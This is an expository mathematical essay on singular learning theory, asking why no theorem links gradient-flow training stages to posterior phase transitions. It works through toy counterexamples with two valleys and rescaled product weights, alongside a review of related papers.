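# Why no theorem links a gradient trajectory to a sequence of posterior phases

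## Training stages, posterior phases and the missing theorem

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators built for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. The theory concerns Bayesian learning, in which a probability distribution over parameters changes as data come in. Engineers instead train neural networks by starting from a single random setting of the parameters and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce a measure of error. Both processes can go in stages, and since 2023 several researchers have conjectured that the stages correspond, with training time standing in for the number of samples. Nobody has proved this, and even formulating the theorem takes some work.

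Consider a training run first. Write $w$ for the parameters of the network, a long list of real numbers, and $L(w)$ for the loss, the average error that the network makes with those parameters. Gradient descent changes $w$ in small steps, each in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. In the limit of infinitely small steps it becomes gradient flow,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla L(w),$$

which is one point moving through parameter space. Along its path $dL/dt = -\|\nabla L\|^2$, so the loss never rises. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which replaces the gradient at each step with an estimate from a small random batch of examples, so that the path jitters.

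The loss curve of such a run often has long plateaus with sharp drops between them. A common cause is a saddle, which is a critical point of the loss (a point where the gradient vanishes) from which the loss still decreases in at least one direction. The gradient is tiny near a saddle, so the run moves slowly there. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives a theorem for two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input by two trainable matrices and apply no nonlinearity. It states that if the starting weights have size of order $\rho$, the run stays near each saddle for a time of order $\log(1/\rho)$ and then moves to the next one in a time of order one. Each drop in the loss adds one singular mode, roughly an independent input-output pattern. A training transition is the passage of a run from the neighbourhood of one critical point to that of another.

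A Bayesian learner has no moving point. It has a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability density over parameters before any data, and after $n$ samples it has the posterior

$$p(w \mid D_n) \propto \varphi(w)\, e^{-nL_n(w)}.$$

Here $L_n$ is the average loss on those $n$ samples, and the loss of one sample is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. In the regular models of classical statistics, the posterior narrows to a Gaussian around the best parameter as $n$ grows. In singular models, most of the posterior mass can lie in one region of parameter space up to some sample size and in a quite different region soon after. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, sampled the posterior of a small autoencoder and saw the mass shift from one geometric arrangement of the weights to another between about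 600 and 700 samples. In this second picture, the posterior changes with the number of samples, and no optimizer runs.

### Volume near a minimum

Two things decide how much posterior mass a region holds: how well its best parameter fits the data, and how many other parameters in the region fit nearly as well. The learning coefficient measures the second. Take a region in which $w^*$ minimizes the loss, write $K(w) = L(w) - L(w^*)$ for the excess loss, and let $v(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of the parameters in the region with $K(w) \le \varepsilon$. If $K$ is real-analytic (near every point it equals a convergent power series) and the prior is smooth and positive, then as $\varepsilon \to 0$

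$$v(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\bigl(\log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. In a small neighbourhood of a single parameter, the exponent is called the local learning coefficient. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) uses this definition and illustrates it with $w^2$ and $a^2b^2$. The exponent for the quartic $w^4$ is just as quick to compute.

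For $K = w^2$ on the interval $[-1,1]$, the condition $K \le \varepsilon$ means $|w| \le \varepsilon^{1/2}$, an interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. For $K = w^4$ the interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. The case $K = a^2b^2$ on the square $[-1,1]^2$ takes an integral. Put $\delta = \varepsilon^{1/2}$, so that the condition becomes $|ab| \le \delta$. In the quadrant where $a$ and $b$ are positive, every $b$ qualifies as long as $a \le \delta$, which gives area $\delta$; for larger $a$ only $b \le \delta/a$ qualifies, which gives $\int_\delta^1 (\delta/a)\,da = \delta \log(1/\delta)$. Four quadrants together make

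$$4\varepsilon^{1/2} + 2\varepsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\varepsilon).$$

The logarithmic term dominates as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. The table also includes the ordinary two-dimensional bowl for comparison. The last column gives the share of the interval or square where the excess loss is at most 0.0001.

| Excess loss | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Share of near-optimal parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
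| $w^2$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1% |
| $w^4$ | 1/4 | 1 | 10% |
| $a^2b^2$ | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% |
| $a^2+b^2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.008% |

A smaller $\lambda$ means a more degenerate minimum, with a larger volume of nearby parameters that have almost the same loss. In the 2024 AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, gives a rule of thumb for simple cases. If the loss near a minimum looks like a sum of squares of some of the coordinates, $\lambda$ is half the number of squares. A model with ten parameters, eight of which appear in the sum, has $\lambda = 4$, while a regular model with ten parameters has $\lambda = 5$.

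### Watanabe's expansion and its local version

The free energy is minus the logarithm of the integral that normalizes the posterior:

$$F_n = -\log \int e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

A region's free energy is the negative log of the integral restricted to that region. The region's share of the posterior is this integral divided by the total, so the region with the lowest free energy holds the most mass.

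Volume enters as follows. Pretend for a moment that the empirical loss $L_n$ equals the expected loss $L$. Then, apart from the factor $e^{-nL(w^*)}$, the integral is

$$\int e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw = n\int_0^\infty e^{-n\varepsilon}\,v(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon \;\approx\; c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}.$$

In words, after $n$ samples a parameter still counts if its excess loss is below about $1/n$, and the volume of such parameters is about $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking minus the logarithm turns the power into $\lambda \log n$. Watanabe's theorem establishes the same form for the real, random $L_n$, which is the hard part:

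$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

Here $w_0$ is an optimal parameter, and the remainder $O_p(1)$ stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows. In a regular model with $d$ parameters, $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$, so the formula reduces to the classical penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$ per parameter.

The theorem assumes that the samples are independent draws from one distribution, that the parameters range over a compact set, and that the log-likelihood is real-analytic in the parameters. It also requires a variance condition. Let $f(x,w)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the optimal parameter gives to a sample $x$ divided by the probability that $w$ gives it. Near the optimal set, the mean of $f^2$ must be at most a constant times the mean of $f$. This keeps the random part of $L_n$ from outweighing the effect of the geometry. Levine states the theorem for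 a model that can represent the true distribution exactly.

To speak of stages one needs the expansion for parts of parameter space. Chen and colleagues cover the space with finitely many regions, each with a point $w^*_\alpha$ in its interior that minimizes the loss on that region, and call the regions phases. If the variance condition holds on a phase $\alpha$, Watanabe's expansion applies to that phase by itself, with $w^*_\alpha$ as the optimal parameter and with a learning coefficient $\lambda_\alpha$ and a multiplicity $m_\alpha$ of its own. The two largest terms of the phase's free energy are

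$$F_n(\alpha) \approx nL_n(w^*_\alpha) + \lambda_\alpha\log n,$$

and the multiplicity again enters only at order $\log\log n$.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends Watanabe's theorem to agents that learn from rewards. In that setting, the variance condition holds automatically at a global minimum, under an assumption on the rewards, but it has to be verified at a degenerate local minimum that is not global. In a sequence of phases with falling loss, every phase except the last is of this second kind. The local formula also requires a minimum, whereas many training plateaus occur at saddles, where the volume definition of $\lambda$ fails.

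### When two phases swap

Take two phases, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and write $\Delta$ for the value at $\beta$ minus the value at $\alpha$. Following Chen and colleagues, collect the prior mass of each phase and all terms of order $\log\log n$ or smaller into a constant $c$, and replace $L_n$ by $L$. The difference of free energies is then

$$F_n(\beta) - F_n(\alpha) \approx n\,\Delta L + \Delta\lambda\,\log n + \Delta c,$$

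and the two phases hold equal mass when

$$n\,\Delta L + \Delta\lambda\,\log n + \Delta c = 0.$$

A solution at which the sign changes is a critical sample size, and the swap there is a posterior phase transition.

The loss term grows in proportion to $n$, because every new sample adds its share of loss, while the learning-coefficient term grows only as $\log n$. So if $\beta$ has lower loss and a higher learning coefficient, $\alpha$ can lead while the logarithmic term outweighs the linear one, but $\beta$ must lead eventually. Under this approximation, the last swap cannot be towards higher loss. If $\beta$ has lower loss and a learning coefficient no higher than that of $\alpha$, and $\Delta c = 0$, then $\beta$ leads at every $n > 1$ and there is no swap.

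Some made-up numbers, from no experiment, show the sizes involved. Let $\Delta L = -0.01$, $\Delta\lambda = 1$ and $\Delta c = 0$. At $n = 100$ the difference is $-1 + 4.6 = 3.6$, so $\alpha$ holds $e^{3.6}$, about 37, times as much mass as $\beta$. The two are level at $n \approx 647$. At $n = 2000$ the difference is $-12.4$ and $\beta$ is ahead by more than 200,000 to one. (The equation has another solution just above $n = 1$, where a formula for large $n$ means nothing.)

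The constant has a large effect on the critical size. In this example, the critical size becomes about 878 with $\Delta c = 2$ and about 399 with $\Delta c = -2$. With $\Delta c = -4$ there is no crossing and $\beta$ leads throughout, because the largest value that $-0.01n + \log n - 4$ reaches is about $-0.4$, at $n = 100$. A prior with 55 times the density on $\beta$'s region would be enough to produce this shift in the constant. Elliott and colleagues note that, in general, changing the prior can delay or remove a transition.

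The crossing equation is a good approximation based on a theorem, but not quite a corollary of it. Watanabe's expansion describes the limit of large $n$, where the lower-loss phase always wins if the loss gap is fixed. The swap happens at some finite $n$, where the constant terms have no explicit bounds. One could push the swap to infinity by considering a family of problems in which the gap $\Delta L$ shrinks to zero, but then the remainders would have to stay bounded across the whole family. The equation also replaces $L_n$ with $L$. Because $n\,\Delta L_n$ fluctuates by order $\sqrt{n}$ between datasets, the critical size varies too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the tension between an asymptotic formula and a finite-$n$ comparison, and treat the formula's validity for a given system as something to test.

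### Training time in place of sample size

In 2023, researchers from singular learning theory and AI alignment launched developmental interpretability, a programme that studies networks by following how their structure forms during training. Its founding conjecture was that most of the sudden changes reported over training time are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense, meaning phase transitions of the Bayesian posterior. Later that year Chen and colleagues proposed a more careful version, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that a posterior transition between the same two phases underlies each training transition.

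A small calculation, for a regular model and with expected loss in place of empirical loss, gives some support for treating training time like sample size. Suppose the loss in one direction is $\tfrac12 h(w-w^*)^2$, gradient flow starts at $w_0$, and a Gaussian prior with variance $s^2$ is centred at the same point. Gradient flow reduces the initial error to a fraction $e^{-ht}$ after time $t$, and the posterior mean reduces it to a fraction $1/(1+nhs^2)$ after $n$ samples. If the loss has several such directions with different curvatures $h$, both processes learn the steep ones first. The error in each direction halves at $t = (\log 2)/h$ under gradient flow and at $n = 1/(hs^2)$ for the posterior mean, so setting $n = t/(s^2\log 2)$, or about $1.44\,t/s^2$, matches the halfway points in every direction.

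The match depends on the threshold: for 90% learned instead of half, the rule becomes $n \approx 3.9\,t/s^2$. The error decays exponentially in training time but like $1/n$ in the posterior, and no single function $n(t)$ maps one whole error curve onto the other for two different curvatures at once. The model also has a single minimum and no phases. It makes the conjecture plausible as an informal picture but does not address the singular case.

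The substitution also doesn't correspond to anything that literally happens in ordinary training. A run on a fixed dataset of $N$ samples moves downhill on $L_N$ from its first step to its last, and gradient flow uses all $N$ samples at every instant. The posteriors for smaller $n$, such as 100 or 200 samples, are well defined, but the algorithm never computes them.

One way to assign a sample count to SGD is to add up the examples it has used. Elliott and colleagues do this for reinforcement learning, where each step draws new trajectories. After $S$ steps with batches of size $B$, information from $B \cdot S$ trajectories has influenced the weights, so they set $n = B \cdot S$ to align training with the sequence of posteriors as closely as possible. This count is well defined when each step uses fresh data, but it breaks down when data are repeated. In some of their experiments, Chen and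 colleagues trained on 1,000 samples for 4,500 epochs (passes through the data), so SGD processed 4.5 million examples, while the posterior for that dataset stops at $n = 1000$. The conjecture as usually stated doesn't specify whether the end of training corresponds to a thousand samples or several million.

In the AXRP interview, Murfet said that carrying a prediction from Bayesian learning over to the examples that SGD accumulates was "not a theoretically justified step"; one assumes that the processes are similar, makes the prediction, and then tests it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) later took the same approach. It models the optimizer's trajectory with an idealized Bayesian learning process, derives predictions about how the influence of individual training examples changes between stages, and tests them on networks trained with ordinary optimizers. This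 is a reasonable method, but a successful prediction supports the conjecture only to the extent that no other account of training would have predicted the same thing.

### Existence, order and timing

The claim that training stages correspond to posterior phases could mean several things, some much stronger than others. The literature does not separate these meanings in quite this way, but stating a theorem requires choosing one.

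The weakest version is **existence**: whenever a training run passes from phase $\alpha$ to phase $\beta$, there is a sample size below which $\alpha$ has more posterior mass and above which $\beta$ has more. Gradient flow cannot raise the loss, so $\Delta L < 0$ for any transition it makes between critical points. Constants aside, a proof would still have to show that the learning coefficient rises, $\Delta\lambda > 0$, by enough that this sample size falls in the range where the expansion holds. Existence would not imply that every posterior transition has a counterpart in training. Chen and colleagues state that there is no necessary relation between the two kinds of transition, and that a posterior transition may have no counterpart in training if, for example, a high barrier separates the regions.

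**Order** is the stronger condition that the run visits the phases in the same sequence in which they come to dominate the posterior. Existence does not imply it. Suppose a run has plateaus at $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, in that order, with losses 0.03, 0.025 and 0.01, learning coefficients 1, 2 and 3, and equal constants (invented numbers again). The crossing equation puts the swap between $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ at $n \approx 1457$ and the one between $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at $n \approx 399$. Both training transitions therefore have posterior counterparts, but in the wrong order. Since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ swap at $n \approx 647$, the posterior goes straight from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, and $\gamma$ does not hold the most mass at any sample size.

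The posterior passes through the middle phase only if the first step reduces the loss more per unit of learning coefficient than the second. In the example, the first step reduces it by 0.005 per unit and the second by 0.015, so the condition fails. The definition of gradient flow doesn't impose this condition, so a theorem about the order of phases would have to derive it from special features of the model, the data or the starting weights.

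The **timing** version requires a single increasing function $n(t)$ that maps the time of each training transition to the critical sample size of its counterpart. For one run, this adds nothing to agreement in order, because if two finite lists of events come in the same sequence, one can always draw an increasing curve through the matched points. The claim has content only if the function is the same across many runs, say for all targets that a given architecture might learn, or if a formula fixes it in advance from quantities such as the learning rate and the batch size. The rule $n = B \cdot S$ is a candidate for such a formula. A theorem about timing would let someone read a critical sample size off a loss curve. Taken at face value, the phrase "training time stands in for sample size" suggests this version, which has the least support.

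All three versions also need to specify which training runs they cover, because a gradient trajectory depends on where it starts. The posterior has a prior but no starting point, and the conjecture leaves open how that prior should relate to the distribution of initial weights.

### What the recent literature has and lacks

In September 2026 Levine called it "a central open question" whether singular learning theory's geometric account of Bayesian prediction also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. His survey lists a version of this question among its open problems for mathematicians, and proposes starting with deep linear networks because both the geometry and the gradient dynamics are explicit there. Even in that case, mathematicians must first find the right definition of the invariant at each plateau before they can prove or refute that it increases as the loss falls.

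In a version of their paper dated November 2026, Elliott and colleagues prove a free energy formula for a generalized posterior over an agent's policies, and they observe staged training in a small gridworld. They don't formally link the two, and they acknowledge that the relationship between the posterior and, for example, the distribution of SGD endpoints is "yet to be formally characterized". They use the theory to generate predictions to test by experiment.

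Work on noisy dynamics has come closest to relating the learning coefficient to time. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies how the singularities of the loss on one fixed sample affect SGD and related processes. Singular learning theory instead concerns the expected loss as the sample grows, and the paper calls a rigorous connection between the two "an interesting problem". *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (Wang and Zhu, November 2026) later proved a formula for the mean time a Langevin diffusion, which is gradient flow with random noise of constant strength added, takes to cross a barrier from one set of perfect solutions to another. The formula contains $\lambda$ and $m$ for the starting set. For a fixed barrier and weak enough noise, a smaller $\lambda$ means a longer mean crossing time.

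That theorem does link the learning coefficient to the duration of a stage, but it isn't the missing theorem. Its two sets have equal loss, so the loss doesn't fall in steps. The crossing happens only because of the noise, and gradient flow without noise would never cross. The sample size doesn't grow, so there is no sequence of posteriors to compare with. Wang and Zhu add that extending the result to SGD would require controlling noise that changes with the position of the weights.

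The lack of a theorem doesn't prove that one is impossible. To disprove the statement, one would have to make it precise and find a counterexample: a model, a dataset and a starting point that satisfy the hypotheses but not the conclusion. Even then, a version with stronger hypotheses could be true.

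## Two separate basins: the trajectory stays while the posterior moves

The conjecture would be false if it covered every loss function. The invented ten-parameter landscape below is a counterexample. It has two valleys separated by a ridge, and it is simple enough to work out both the posterior and gradient flow by hand.

Let the parameter space have volume 1, with a uniform prior, which then has density 1 everywhere. In valley A, write $x$ for four of the parameters and $y$ for the other six. The loss there is

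$$L = 0.01 + \tfrac12\|x\|^2,$$

with $y$ anywhere in a unit cube, so changes in $y$ have no effect. In valley B, write $z$ for all ten coordinates, with the origin at the bottom of the valley. The loss there is $L = \tfrac12\|z\|^2$. Half the number of squares gives $\lambda = 2$ for A and $\lambda = 5$ for B.

Watanabe's theorem assumes a real-analytic loss, which cannot be exactly flat across a cube and then rise at its walls, so the theorem doesn't cover this landscape. Both integrals have closed forms, so the example doesn't depend on the theorem.

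### How the mass moves from A to B

Each squared direction contributes a factor $\int e^{-nu^2/2}\,du = \sqrt{2\pi/n}$ to a region's integral, and each flat direction contributes 1. With expected loss in place of empirical loss, the two integrals are

$$Z_A = e^{-0.01n}\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{2}, \qquad Z_B = \left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{5}.$$

These formulas include the Gaussian tails beyond the ridge, which are negligible once $n$ reaches a few hundred. Taking minus the logarithms and subtracting gives

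$$F_n(B) - F_n(A) = -0.01n + 3\log n - 3\log 2\pi.$$

The leading terms alone put the critical sample size at about 2,325. The constant $-3\log 2\pi \approx -5.5$ brings it down to about 1,676.

| $n$ | Odds, A to B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3,400 : 1 | 99.97% |
| 1,000 | 183 : 1 | 99.5% |
| 1,400 | 9 : 1 | 90% |
| 1,676 | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 1,940 | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| 2,325 | 1 : 247 | 0.4% |
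| 3,000 | 1 : 98,000 | 0.001% |

Watanabe (2024) writes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that in these transitions the selected parameter set "jumps from a neighborhood to another one as sample size increases". But here the mass moves gradually, with the odds going from 9:1 for A to 9:1 for B over about 540 samples, roughly a third of the critical size.

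The word "jump" suits the free energy better. Watanabe shows that the total free energy of $K$ regions is at most $\log K$ below the smallest of their individual free energies. For two regions, this difference is at most $\log 2 \approx 0.7$, while both free energies are near 28 at the critical size, so the change from one curve to the other looks like a corner. As the loss gap shrinks, the shift in odds becomes sharper relative to the critical size, but only slowly. With a gap of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the critical size is about 24,850, and the same change in odds still takes about 20% of it.

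With a real dataset, sampling noise also affects when the tie occurs. Suppose the best parameters of A and B predict Gaussians of equal variance and B's prediction is the truth. A loss gap of 0.01 then means that the log-likelihood ratio of one sample has variance 0.02, so the total over 1,676 samples has a standard deviation of about 5.8. Odds of 9:1 correspond to log odds of only 2.2. The tie can therefore come several hundred samples earlier or later than the formula gives, and the basin with more posterior mass can change more than once as samples arrive.

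### Where gradient flow ends

Near the bottom of A, gradient flow has the solution

$$x(t) = e^{-t}x(0), \qquad y(t) = y(0).$$

A run that starts in A's basin, the set of points from which the flow leads to A, converges to a point with loss 0.01. The sample size doesn't change where it converges, because multiplying the loss by $n$, as the posterior's exponent does, only makes the run follow the same curve $n$ times as fast. At $n = 3{,}000$, 99.999% of the posterior mass is in B, but the run is still in A.

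One could start many runs at points drawn from the prior and count how many end in B. Suppose the quadratic shape of B extends to a ridge at distance 0.5 from its minimum, and every run that starts farther out ends in A. A ten-dimensional ball of that radius has volume $\tfrac{\pi^5}{120}(0.5)^{10} \approx 0.0025$, so about 0.25% of the runs end in B and the rest end in A.

*A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this. For a loss with countably many local minima, and under technical assumptions, the probability that gradient flow from a random start ends at a given minimum equals the starting distribution's mass on that minimum's basin. They stress that this limiting distribution is not the Bayesian posterior. The theorem as stated excludes a continuum of minima, such as the bottom of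 A, but they note that a similar result is available for that case.

Before any data arrive ($n = 0$), the posterior equals the prior, so the posterior shares of the two basins are also 99.75% and 0.25%. Gradient flow moves every start downhill within its own basin, so the share of starts in each basin stays fixed, but the posterior shares change as data arrive.

At large $n$, posterior mass depends on the loss near the minima, while the outcome of random starts depends on where the ridge lies. If the ridge around B moves from distance 0.5 to 0.6, the volume of the basin grows by a factor of $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$, so about 1.5% of the runs now end in B. The posterior at $n = 1{,}676$ barely changes, because less than one part in $10^{80}$ of B's Gaussian mass lies beyond distance 0.5.

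### Basin volume and posterior mass in higher dimensions

The shape of the loss near a minimum determines the learning coefficient but is a poor guide to the volume of the whole basin. Research on coupled oscillators describes both basins with tentacles and a compact basin. *Basins with tentacles* (2021) defines a basin as octopus-like if a ray from the attractor in a random direction has a nonzero chance of meeting the basin in separate intervals, and argues that such basins should be common in high-dimensional systems. *The tentacles landscape* (2026) reports that local approximations by hypercubes completely fail to capture basin volume in the Kuramoto model, a standard model of synchronization. But *Rare but stable* (2026) found no tentacles in a model whose oscillators also move through space. The system returned to its previous state after small disturbances but practically never after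 large ones, so the basin was a compact core.

In neural networks, basin volume and posterior mass may happen to agree. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compares them for functions instead of regions. A function's posterior probability includes all the weights that compute it, and its basin of attraction is, loosely, the set of starting weights from which the optimizer reaches it. The two correlate well in the paper's experiments. The paper's heuristic explanation is that prior probabilities differ hugely between functions, so a function with a very large volume plausibly has a large basin of attraction too. However, Adam, a widely used relative of SGD, found almost all the functions with high posterior probability but also many with low probability.

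In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think that training real networks probably does not sample from the posterior. They find a weaker claim more plausible, that relative volumes govern which basin training ends up in. In the example, for gradient flow with starts drawn from the prior, this claim holds exactly when the volumes are those of whole basins, but not in general when they are those of the low-loss regions at the bottoms.

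In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) measured a related gap in networks whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$. They used a Monte Carlo method to estimate the test accuracy of a typical weight setting that classifies every training image correctly. Such a setting is a typical draw from the posterior if the prior is uniform and the likelihood rules out any training error. Across three architectures and two image datasets, the same networks trained by gradient descent had test accuracy 21 to 30 percentage points higher than this estimate with 30 training images, and 5 to 14 points higher with 600.

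The gap generally shrank with more data, though for one architecture it widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. Even a gap of zero would be weak evidence for the conjecture, because two distributions over weights can have the same typical accuracy and still concentrate in different regions.

### A training transition without a posterior transition

Now give the narrow valley the higher loss. Let valley C have loss $0.01 + \tfrac12\|z\|^2$ in all ten directions, and let valley D have loss $\tfrac12\|x\|^2$ in four directions and be flat over a unit cube in the other six. The difference of free energies becomes

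$$F_n(D) - F_n(C) = -0.01n - 3\log n + 3\log 2\pi.$$

This is negative for every $n \ge 7$, and at $n = 100$ D already holds about 11,000 times as much mass as C. The expression crosses zero just above $n = 6$, where the Gaussians are wider than the valleys and the formula is not valid.

A noisy run that starts in C can cross the ridge and settle in D, after a wait that depends on the height of the ridge and the strength of the noise. Its loss curve would show a plateau at 0.01 and then a drop. The posterior has no matching transition, because D holds more mass than C at every sample size where the formula applies. D has both a lower loss and a lower learning coefficient, so if the constants were equal, it would hold more mass at every sample size. The constant is about 5.5 higher at D, which favors C, but D still overtakes C before the sample size is large enough for the formula to be valid.

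Neither kind of transition implies the other on a general landscape. With A and B, the posterior moves and the run doesn't. Chen and colleagues also report a posterior transition that they never saw in training. With C and D, the run moves without a corresponding posterior transition. The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis could still hold, because it concerns only the transitions that occur in neural network training. But a proof of it has to use some property of networks, their data or their starting weights that rules out pairs of valleys like C and D.

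### One run, many runs and time averages

So far "the run" has meant a single trajectory, but a theorem could also compare the posterior with the distribution of many trajectories at a given time, or with the time average of one trajectory. Each comparison would need different assumptions.

A single trajectory at time $t$ is a point, while the posterior has a density and so gives every individual point probability zero. The total variation distance between a point mass at the trajectory's position and the posterior, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set, is therefore always 1, the maximum. At $n = 1{,}676$, half of the posterior mass is in A and half is in B, but a point can't be in both. Even within A, the posterior spreads evenly over the flat cube, while the trajectory keeps its initial value of $y$.

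A theorem about one run can therefore only compare the phase that contains the run's current point with the phase that holds the most posterior mass. It would need a definition of phase that includes the plateaus of training and a rule that pairs training times with sample sizes. It would also need a reason for the run to leave a phase at about the time that phase stops holding the most mass, and there is no such reason for a run in A.

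The distribution of many runs at time $t$ has a density if the starting distribution has one, so one can compare it with the posterior in full. Under gradient flow, the density $p$ obeys

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot(p\,\nabla L),$$

which moves probability downhill and never across a ridge. In the example, the share of B stays at 0.25%, or at 1.5% with the wider ridge. Its posterior share goes from 0.03% at $n = 500$ to 99.999% at $n = 3{,}000$, so no increasing function $n(t)$ can make the shares agree throughout. A theorem would have to tie the starting distribution to the prior, and it would need either a landscape without such ridges or a mechanism that carries probability across them at the right rate.

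Noise can, in principle, move a trajectory from one basin to another. Wild and colleagues show that the end points of independent Langevin diffusions converge to a distribution of posterior form as time goes to infinity. In their test of 20 runs on a one-dimensional loss with 2,000 minima, however, noisy and noise-free runs from the same starts ended in almost the same places, because each noisy run stayed in one valley. Scherlis and Belrose similarly say that a stochastic-gradient version of Langevin sampling is a Bayesian sampler in theory but needs "unrealistically long mixing times".

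The time average of one trajectory gives the fraction of time the run spends in each region. Without noise, it converges to a point mass at the run's final position. With constant noise, it can approximate a posterior. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior*, a worked example, fits a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation to a fixed dataset of 200 points. It sets the learning rate so that the noise matches the sample size, and reports that a histogram of the SGD path closely matches the exact posterior. The match can only be approximate, because for small steps the variance of the standard deviation parameter along the path should be about twice its posterior variance.

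The same page repeats the comparison for a singular model, a mixture of two Gaussians in which $a$ is the weight of one component and $b$ is its mean. The path averages $a = 0.31$ and $b = 0.20$, while the posterior means are 0.34 and 0.24, and the distribution of points along the path differs systematically in shape from the posterior. The best fit is at $a = 0.49$ and $b = 0.14$, so the path's average is closer to the posterior mean than to the best fit. The standard Gaussian approximation to SGD would instead centre the path on the best fit.

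A time average could match a whole sequence of posteriors only if the noise had the right long-run distribution at each sample size and the run had enough time at each size to cross between A and B many times. Ordinary training passes through each stage once. If a noisy run spends the first three quarters of its time in A and the rest in B, its time average assigns 75% to A, and training longer in B lowers that share even if the dataset never changes.

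## Two features with rescaled weights: same posterior, different order of learning

In the example with valleys A and B, a ridge kept gradient flow from following the posterior. The next example has no such ridge. Gradient flow learns both features, and the only question is in which order.

The model has two independent features, and it fits each one with a product of two weights. A feature of strength $s$ contributes the loss

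$$\tfrac12(s-ab)^2,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are its weights. This is a two-layer linear network cut down to one input-output pattern at a time. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that the full network splits into such pieces when the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the starting weights line up with the patterns.

### The learning curve of a product

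Gradient flow on this loss is

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(s-ab).$$

Both $a^2$ and $b^2$ change at the rate $2ab(s-ab)$, so their difference never changes. A balanced start, with $a=b$, therefore stays balanced. Write $p=ab$ for the product. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(s-p) = 2p(s-p).$$

This is the logistic equation, and from a small starting value $p_0$ its solution is an S-shaped curve,

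$$p(t) = \frac{s}{1+(s/p_0-1)\,e^{-2st}}.$$

The product reaches $s/2$ when the second term in the denominator equals 1, which happens at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\log\left(\frac{s}{p_0}-1\right).$$

Suppose the first feature has $s=1$, the second has $s=0.5$, and both start at $p_0=10^{-4}$. The halfway times are 4.61 and 8.52, so gradient flow learns the stronger feature first.

The wait is long because the gradient is small when the weights are small. Near $a=b=0$ its two components are about $-sb$ and $-sa$. The weights grow like $e^{st}$ and must grow by a large factor before the loss visibly changes. Halving $s$ halves the gradient at the same weights and roughly doubles the wait. A smaller $p_0$ also lengthens the wait, but only logarithmically. Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, classify such escapes by the exponent $\alpha$ for which $p$ grows at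 a rate proportional to $p^\alpha$ near zero. As the starting value of $p$ goes to zero, the escape time stays finite for $\alpha<1$, diverges logarithmically for $\alpha=1$, and diverges as a power law for $\alpha>1$. The exponent is $1$ for two layers and $4/3$ for three.

The S-curve also depends on balance. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) solves the unbalanced case and finds exponential learning curves in another limit. Suppose the second feature in the example starts with weights $c \approx 1$ and $d \approx 10^{-4}$. Their product is still $10^{-4}$, but the feature's halfway time is now about 0.66, and the weaker feature is learned first. The order can also be reversed without changing the starting function or the balance.

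### Stretching the coordinates of one feature

Keep $c$ and $d$ for the second feature's weights, with a balanced start again. Substitute $c=2u$ and $d=2v$, and run gradient flow on $u$ and $v$. The network can represent exactly the same functions as before, and the product is $q=cd=4uv$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 4v(s-q), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = 4u(s-q), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = 8q(s-q).$$

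The equation for $q$ has the same form as before but runs four times as fast, so from the same starting function the halfway time falls from 8.52 to 2.13. The first feature still takes 4.61, so the second feature is now learned first.

A factor of $\kappa$ divides the time by $\kappa^2$, and any factor above 1.36 reverses the order here. With more features, choosing a separate factor for each can produce any order. The substitution has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate of $c$ and $d$ by $\kappa^2$, so changing the order doesn't require unusual coordinates.

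The posterior doesn't change if we apply the same change of variables to the prior. If the old prior density was $\varphi(c,d)$, the new one is $4\varphi(2u,2v)$, where the 4 compensates for the smaller area. Every region then has the same free energy as before, including constants, for every dataset and every $n$. The posterior over functions is also the same.

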